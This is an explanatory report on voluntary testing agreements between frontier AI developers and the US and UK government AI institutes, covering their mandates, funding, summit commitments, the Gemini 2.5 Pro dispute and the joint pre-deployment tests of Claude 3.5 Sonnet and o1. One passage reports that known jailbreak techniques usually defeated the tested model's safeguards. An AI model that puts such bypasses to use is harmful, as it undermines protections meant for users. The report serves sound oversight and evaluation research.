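# Testing agreements between frontier AI developers and the US and UK government AI institutes: purpose, control and public accountability

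## The two institutes and what a testing arrangement contains

The US and UK governments each run a body that tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before the public can use them. The American one is a center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has been part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, since July 2026. The companies that build these models, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and they take part voluntarily. In this report, an arrangement is any standing cooperation between a developer and an institute, whether signed or informal, and an agreement is a signed arrangement. Most of the terms and results remain unpublished.

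### The US center

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) describes as a pivot away from "safety". By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, as the Associated Press explained in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). NIST also uses the term as the title of its AI topic page, *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017 and was revised on 30 September 2026.

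The stated purpose changed along with the names. Under Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new body to support "safe, secure, and transparent development". A March 2026 slide presentation (NIST, 2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, none of which includes the word "safety": spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

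The testing seems to have changed less. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) cites two sources familiar with the center who said it was continuing model testing and research as it had under Biden. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (August 2026) reports that the center describes its work as measuring "demonstrable risks" and studies whether hostile actors could use a model to help develop chemical or biological weapons. The center is also meant to be the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). It still belongs to the Commerce Department, although AP's sources said its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

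### The UK institute

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its mission then was to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems", according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from the aerospace and defence trade association ADS, attributes the change to a focus on national security and crime prevention.

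The mission statement changed by only a few words. The AI Security Institute now aims to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and adds that it develops and tests mitigations. In both versions the audience is governments, with no mention of informing the public, which is relevant to the later question of who should see the results.

The institute spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT, The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Responsibility for the institute and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

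### What neither body can do

Neither institute is a regulator. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model, and neither can block a release.

In early 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute published its approach to evaluations and called itself "an independent evaluator". A summary by techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, said that the institute "is not a regulator" and that its tests were meant to give early warning of potential harm, not to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe".

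In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute access beforehand, though it had given access to comparable US bodies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had received the model.

NIST says the US center's tests lead to "voluntary product improvements". According to Transformer, no one in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to the center, and no statute sets out its responsibilities. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish such a center in law.

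The US government does have the power to stop a model, but in 2026 that power lay elsewhere in the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. In June of that year the department temporarily imposed export controls that affected Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested Mythos days before the model went offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The officials responsible did not have to follow the center's findings.

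AP compares this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The AI institutes test models that developers have agreed to lend them, but they share only some of the data with the public and do not prescribe national standards.

### Money and staff

AP puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's. Official documents support both figures, with some qualifications.

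The American figure comes from Congress's explanatory statement for the 2026 fiscal year. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement provides "up to $10,000,000" for work through the center and "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research as a whole. The spending act gives the statement formal effect on how agencies allocate the money, as the text in the Congressional Record (2026) shows. FedScoop reported in July 2024 that Congress had also given NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute.

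In an October 2025 spending plan, DSIT (2025) gave the British institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. DSIT said the £60 million a year would be enough to maintain current operations, but warned that all its figures were a guide. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, which gives AP's figure of one-eighth.

Transformer reports a smaller gap, with the UK institute receiving almost six times the center's funding. It counts a $10 million loan to the center, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. That brings the center's funding to about $15 million for 2026. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. By either funding estimate, the United States spends far less than the UK on testing frontier developers, although it is home to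 most of them.

### From signature to publication

Arrangements differ, but most of them pass through the same stages.

Testing arrangements usually start with a document. The UK institute has used memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which are signed statements of shared intent that normally have no legal force. US law offers a more binding option, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party, with its own confidentiality rules. NIST did not say in its May 2026 announcement which legal form the new agreements took, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether a developer must give the center access to any particular model. Some arrangements begin without a signed document. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that in 2023 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised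 the UK government early access.

Next the developer provides a model. If testers can use it before the public can, they have pre-deployment access. What they learn depends heavily on which version they receive. Developers add safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or running a filter that blocks dangerous answers. If a tester asks such a model for help with a biological weapon and it refuses, the refusal alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked the answer. A reduced-safeguard model, which has some or all of these protections removed, lets the tester see the underlying ability. NIST says that developers "frequently" provide such versions. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a further category, the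 covered frontier model, for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

Someone must also choose the evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers want the safeguards off when they measure ability, but they need the version the public will get when they measure the safeguards. techUK listed the UK institute's early areas as misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential on the ground that disclosure could allow manipulation. This is a fair reason, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, but confidentiality also prevents outside scientists from judging whether the tests are any good.

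People from outside the institute may also help run the tests. In the US, evaluators from across government can take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified environments. Evaluators can therefore ask a model questions whose correct answers are secret.

Testing methods are still unsettled, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who co-wrote a paper on agent evaluations, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the final booking was right. An agent can pass that check despite having made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester will find only by reading every step.

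The institute then reports back to the developer, which decides what to fix. The AI Security Institute describes this as part of its collaboration with companies "to improve their safety and security".

Both institutes also share findings within government. The US center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies, and evaluators regularly give feedback through it. The UK institute briefs policymakers at home and in allied governments, and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. It can also write to the prime minister, as it did in a letter dated 29 November 2026, which the government published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The two institutes have a memorandum to share research and model testing. Even so, Politico reported in September 2026, according to ITPro, that the White House had asked OpenAI and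 Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them.

Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. The UK institute said in 2024 that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and would withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security material. The US center stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. The developer can also disclose the testing in its system card, the report it issues with a model to describe the model's tests and risks. Readers may therefore learn of a government test only from the company whose model was tested.

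### What each side gains

A developer gets a second set of testers, some with security knowledge that few companies could hire, and learns of weaknesses while it can still fix them. It also gets a single point of contact with government. OpenAI evidently values this, since by August 2026 it was asking policymakers to give the US center more funding and support.

Access to models before release can let the government learn about a dangerous capability before everyone else does. NIST's aims for the agreements include a clear understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition.

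How much government testing adds is debatable, because developers also run their own evaluations and hire private firms to test their models. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked AP what role government testing then plays. One possible answer is independence, because the developer doesn't pay a government tester. But the tester still relies on the developer for the model, which is the reason to ask the same three questions about every arrangement.

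Whoever controls access decides whether the testers receive a model at all, which version they receive, how long they have it and which safeguards are removed. A promise of "early access" does not specify any of these details.

Several parties may limit which findings are published. The developer may have a right to review a report or keep parts of it confidential, a minister may prefer not to publish, and the institute may withhold material on security grounds. A published summary can therefore be accurate but omit the most important result.

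Anyone checking a testing arrangement from outside must be able to obtain its terms and results without the consent of the developer or the institute. This could be a legislature with the power to call witnesses, an auditor, a court, or a member of the public making a freedom of information request.

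## The promise of early testing and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The UK institute's claim to see models before release rests on promises companies made around two international summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers presented the Bletchley outcome as a deal on early testing, but the official texts commit the companies to much less and assign nobody to check compliance. This led to an open dispute in 2025, when 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledges over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

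### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

In June 2023, before the summit, then prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give UK researchers early access to new models, according to New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023).

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government issued a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). It names ten governments, the European Union and the main developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. The governments also recognised their growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place before and after deployment.

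The statement does not oblige companies to give any particular institute a model before release. It also does not set the practical terms of access or the consequences of refusal.

The wording was also awkward for the UK because it gives governments a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries", and most frontier developers are American. The UK could point to a separate sentence that preserves each government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed in its country. Governments also planned to share results with each other where they could do so safely. Neither provision gives the UK institute a right to test an American model before release.

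Ministers described a firmer arrangement. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the UK's "privileged access" to their models. Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, later told MPs that nine developers had agreed to pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks. By May 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, was describing an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute, as quoted in Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

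Within six months, a shared recognition that testing mattered had become a duty to submit models. The companies may have given ministers firmer assurances in private, but nobody could hold them to assurances the government had not published. The list of companies is also uncertain. Clifford counted nine, while the Ada Lovelace Institute attributes the promise of early access to only four and dates it to before the summit.

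### What Seoul added

The Seoul summit produced a more detailed text. On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework sets out which risks a company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them.

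The passage on outside testing is weak. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agree to assess risks before deployment, and these assessments "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, the companies' home governments and other bodies those governments consider suitable. A company can therefore decide that a government institute's evaluation is not appropriate and still claim to have kept the commitment.

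The text defines a home government as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government, so the UK institute could qualify as an independent evaluator or as a body the US government considered suitable, but not as the home government. Google DeepMind is a harder case because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The British government's list gives the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", which does not settle which country's government is the home government.

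The commitments on disclosure go further. Companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by saying that no government had taken part. They also promise to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, but the text sets no deadline. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that companies may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Each company initially decides for itself whether these exceptions apply.

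Under the Seoul commitments, outsiders could check whether a company had explained who tested its models, but the institutes gained no right to test them.

Voluntary terms are useful in a new field because they let companies try different methods before anyone knows which ones work. But several supporters of the two summits thought such terms would not be enough. At Bletchley, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' international scientific report, welcomed the Seoul commitments but told the British government that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

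### The access reports of spring 2024

By the time the companies signed in Seoul, there were already reports that the earlier promise was not working. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the UK institute test a model before release, a version of Gemini, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given access to unreleased models. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) repeats these claims and says they are a concern "if accurate".

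The committee had little official information to compare them with. In February 2024 the institute announced that it had begun testing. On 17 April the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, faced questions in the Commons about which models the institute would test before release, and she did not confirm any. In May the institute published results for five models, all already available to the public. The announcement and the results showed that the institute was testing models, but they could not confirm or refute a report about unreleased ones.

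Computer Weekly asked DSIT, which then ran the institute, whether voluntary commitments were enough given the problems with access. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and praised the range of countries involved, but did not say whether the three companies had provided their models. After the committee published its report on 28 May, the magazine asked DSIT whether the institute had tested all the promised models before release. It received no response, according to its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

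The committee wanted the government to publish a good deal more:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them and a summary of what it found;
- whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make changes that the institute asked for;
- which models the institute had been unable to obtain, and why, with the names of any developers that had refused.

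A new government responded to the report after a general election. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) records that the committee published the response on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the original report. The government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. It was also still working to secure access agreements with developers for testing before and after release, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. When asked about particular models, the government replied that many details were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to a summary by another law firm, Burges Salmon.

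Commercial sensitivity is a reasonable ground for withholding details of a model that a company has not yet announced, but a much weaker one for refusing to say, once a model is on sale, whether the institute tested it beforehand. The committee had asked for both kinds of information and received neither. Parliament could ask questions, but it depended on the government and the companies for answers.

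### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, its name for a system card. Within days it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who headed product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would collect feedback, improve the model and publish the card when the model was ready for its full launch. Google was not yet late if a release is the moment when a company considers its product finished. But members of the public were already using the model, and calling it experimental did not change any harm it could do.

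The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was short (TIME counted eight pages, Fortune six) and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. It reported "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but concluded that the model had not reached a dangerous level. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, so readers could not tell whether the UK institute was one of them. A longer report seems to have followed in late June, according to the Fortune article *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

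### The letter and Google's answer

On 29 August 2025 the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter signed by 60 members of both houses of Parliament. The signatories, from several parties, included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. They called Google's delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and a breach of trust with governments and the public. They also objected that the original card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK institute had taken part.

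Google DeepMind denied breaking its commitments. A spokesperson said the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other outside testers.

Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March. Without that detail, the previous statement could suggest that the institute had tested the model before its public release. TIME gives no exact date for the sharing, so the institute may have received the model within days or some months later. Its tests could still have influenced later versions, since Google was revising the model, but not the decision to release it in March. A year earlier, Politico had named Google as the only company to have given the institute early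 access.

The Bletchley statement contains no promise of pre-release access, so Google did not breach its text. But Google did fall short of the agreement as Sunak had described it, under which governments and companies would test new models before release.

The parliamentarians had a better case under the Seoul commitments. Google had promised to explain how governments took part in assessing its models, and a reference to unnamed "external testers" hardly does that. For five months after the release, Google did not tell the public whether the UK institute had been involved. Google's best defence is that the commitments set no deadline for the explanation and do not specify which document it must appear in.

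A third pledge dates from July 2023, when Google promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) argued that the pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and that Google had broken it. Google had published a detailed document by the end of April, so the remaining complaint was mainly about timing. Timing matters because a report published a month after release can't help readers judge the model before they start using it. Such a report also doesn't show by itself that the tests were complete when the company decided to release the model.

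Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as Google's, and decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the date of the letter. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London.

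The letter asked Google for three commitments that the Seoul text lacks: to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every government agency and outside tester involved, with the dates of their tests. Outsiders could then compare the test dates with the release date, though they would still be relying on Google's own account unless the institute confirmed it.

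### After the dispute

The government did not make early testing compulsory. Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that Labour would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 ministers had reportedly delayed their plans for regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, all in voluntary collaboration with developers. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers testing before and after release, so the total does not show how often the institute had early access.

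Google DeepMind later signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK government and, in 2026, an agreement with the US center. In January 2026, an MP said in a question to the government that the company had also given the UK institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. The MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

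## The 2024 US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and the first joint tests

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provide for access to their models before release. The summits had not produced any such signed agreements. That autumn the US and UK institutes jointly tested one model from each company, and they published long technical reports on the results. The agreements themselves appear to remain unpublished.

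### The agreement between the two governments

The two institutes could work together because Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, had signed a memorandum of understanding between their governments on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

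The next day the UK government published *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the memorandum's "key elements". The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, cooperate on technical research, consider exchanging staff, and carry out at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model". The summary does not mention joint tests of unreleased models, so the tests that autumn went further than the governments had publicly planned.

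The institutes also agreed to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". If a developer's contract with one institute restricts who may see a result, the memorandum does not appear to override that restriction, so the developer may be able to limit what the other government learns.

Donelan informed MPs of the memorandum on 16 April, in a written statement published by UK Parliament (2024).

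The institutes first shared test results under the memorandum in June, after Anthropic gave the UK institute the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called Anthropic's sharing of the model a rare move and reported that the UK institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The US institute did not yet have an agreement with Anthropic, an American company, and learned about the model from its UK counterpart. By September 2026, the two institutes' positions had reversed with Claude Mythos 5.1.

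### What OpenAI and Anthropic signed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised the US center early access to the company's next major model. OpenAI was facing criticism over safety at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, had claimed it was not keeping a pledge to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety.

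On 29 August 2024 NIST announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company's memorandum "establishes the framework" for the US institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also provide for joint research on how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

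Both companies presented the arrangement as testing before release. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said it would allow the center to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", as quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop noted that the agreements went further than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration had collected from AI companies, because they let the government review models.

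Altman welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" and said it was important that this happened "at the national level", according to SC Media. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that California's legislators were due to vote within days on a bill to regulate AI broadly in the state. Altman's statement did not mention the bill, but a company that opposed state regulation could point to a voluntary federal arrangement as an alternative.

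NIST did not explain the legal effect of the memoranda in its announcement. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, says they are not legally binding. If that is right, the center could not sue either company for withholding a model.

NIST did not attach the text of either memorandum. No copy seems to have become public since, whether from NIST, from the companies or through a freedom of information request. This leaves several important points unknown:

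- what counts as a "major new model", and who decides;
- how long before release the center receives a model, and how long it keeps access;
- whether a developer must supply a reduced-safeguard model;
- whether a developer may review, delay or block a report;
- when the agreement ends.

OpenAI used the arrangement within weeks. In September it released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had recently formalised agreements with the US and UK institutes and had given them early access to a "research version" of the model. The institutes did not publish a joint report on it that autumn, so access under an agreement did not guarantee that the public would see the results.

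The cooperation continued under the Trump administration. In September 2025, NIST (2025) said the renamed center had recently worked with both companies and the UK institute to find security weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had since renegotiated their agreements with the center, so the 2024 terms may no longer apply.

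### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. On 19 November the institutes published their technical report of more than 40 pages, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Their staff had used the model for "a limited period" before its release, but the report does not give the dates or length of that period.

Each institute ran its own evaluations, though the two compared methods and helped each other interpret the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called this "parallel" testing, which is more accurate than "joint".

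The staff first ran a set of practice tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up, such as a broken tool or an unclear instruction, that could cause the model to fail. They corrected these faults and then ran the full evaluations. The institutes compared the results with those of three publicly available models: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

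The evaluations covered four areas.

Both institutes tested cyber abilities with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden string of text. The US center used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges taken from hacking competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and had experts rate their difficulty. The lowest level suits a software engineer who knows little about security, and the next, "apprentice", suits someone with one to three years' professional experience. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

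**Software and AI development.** The US center asked the model to improve other machine-learning models. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The UK institute used its own software engineering and reasoning tasks.

**Biology.** The US center used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than human experts on questions about cloning DNA, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. It roughly matched them on reading data tables and did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. The UK institute also tested biology but withheld its findings.

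Both institutes tested the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by trying to get it to answer requests it should refuse. Known techniques could usually defeat the built-in safeguards they tested. NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, described this as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. It added that developers may have other protections against misuse, so this result could not establish the model's overall risk.

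US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and said nobody should read them as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The tests cost far less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so a user willing to spend more might get better results from the model. The institutes also expected users to find new ways to improve its performance and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

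### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1, the full successor to o1-preview, on 5 December 2024. The institutes published their report on it on 18 December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had again received "a limited period" of access, this time to an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

The early version of o1 also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers rewrote instructions and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Problems remained after the first full run, so they made further corrections and ran everything again. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many evaluations, and made no claims about any other version of o1.

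This time the institutes tested the model's abilities in cyber, biology, and software and AI development, but not its safeguards. The report does not explain why, though it may be because this version lacked its full protections. The comparison models were the same as before, plus the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US center with the cyber work, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber specialists read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the model might perform on real tasks of concern. The cyber part of the report does not attribute any particular finding to these specialists.

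In biology, o1 scored below human experts in most categories and about level with them on data tables. The US center also turned some multiple-choice questions into open ones to see whether models had been picking the right answer by ruling out the others. Scores generally fell, but many of o1's wrong answers were very close. In one case it gave a length of 380 when the correct answer was 379. The UK institute again withheld its biology findings.

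Limited time seriously constrained the testing. The UK institute said it could not assess the "ceiling" of o1's capabilities, or the most the model could do with better tools and guidance. Only two of the institute's cyber challenges required expert skill, and none required the abilities of a state-backed attacker.

### How to read the scores

The table gives the main scores from the two reports, with the best comparison model in brackets. Developers have long since replaced all these models, but the scores still show how far one could rely on this kind of testing.

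| Evaluation | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US center: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK institute: cyber, technical non-expert level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK institute: cyber, apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US center: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK institute: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
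| UK institute: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model was far more capable than those already available to the public. NIST concluded that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models overall, apart from some additional ability in cryptography. On the US cyber challenges o1 led by ten percentage points, but each score had a standard error of about eight points, so the gap alone is weak evidence that o1 was better. o1 also solved every challenge that any other model solved, and three cryptography challenges that none of them did, which is stronger evidence.

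The scores also depended on the set-up. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% at improving machine-learning models in November, but at most 49% in December, when it was one of the comparison models for o1. Its score on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 36% to 46%. The UK institute counted 14 tasks at that level in November and 13 in December, so a single extra success could account for most of the change (five out of 14 is 36%, and six out of 13 is 46%). Differences of a few points between models therefore mean very little, as the testers warned.

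The o1 report also contains an error in its cyber findings. Its opening summary of the cyber results gives o1 a score of 46% at apprentice level, which would put it level with the best comparison model, the upgraded Sonnet. The detailed results and NIST's online summary both give 36%.

### What publication achieved

The institutes published their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 days after the model's release, and their report on o1 13 days after its release. The 28-day delay was longer than Google's delay in publishing its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the institutes shared initial findings with each company before it released its model.

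No public evidence shows that these findings changed a launch decision. The institutes did not recommend for or against release, and their published accounts describe no changes that either company made in response. If the initial findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the weak safeguards, Anthropic released the model despite them. The companies may have fixed other problems privately, but outsiders cannot tell which problems the institutes raised or how the companies responded.

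Publishing the results allowed outsiders to draw their own conclusions. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, concluded from the Sonnet report that the biology and safeguard results revealed "significant shortcomings", a harsher reading than NIST's.

Anthropic also disclosed that the test had taken place, naming both institutes in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* when it launched the model, a month before the institutes published their report.

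The institutes stated that the UK's biology findings were unpublished "at this time" but did not explain why, though security is a plausible reason. The US center's published biology tests covered ordinary research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons, so the public learned nothing from either report about the most serious biological risk.

Readers would be unable to detect other omissions. The reports do not state whether Anthropic or OpenAI could review the text or ask for cuts, and outsiders cannot find out without the memoranda.

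Outside researchers could check part of the US center's work because it relied heavily on public tests. They could run Cybench or LAB-Bench on the released models, although the center had altered some of the tasks. They could not repeat the UK institute's private challenges, so readers must trust those scores. The o1 results were also harder to check because the institutes tested a different version from the one OpenAI released.

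## The UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Between February 2025 and May 2026 the UK announced partnerships with four frontier developers. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and published all three texts, whereas the US agreements of 2024 still appear to be unpublished. The memoranda are mostly about economic growth, public services and science, and each covers the AI Security Institute's work in a few sentences. Microsoft and the institute announced the fourth partnership in short statements and did not release its text.

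None of the published texts gives the institute a right to test a model before release. The memoranda also put the government in an awkward position, because it tests the models of companies whose investment it hopes to attract and whose products it hopes to use.

### The security clauses

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced it the next day in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, along with the institute's change of name. The department presented the deal as a way "to help grow the economy".

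The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions the institute once. Under it, DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through the company's partnership with the institute, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. By then the institute had tested two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, but the memorandum does not commit Anthropic to giving it access to any later model.

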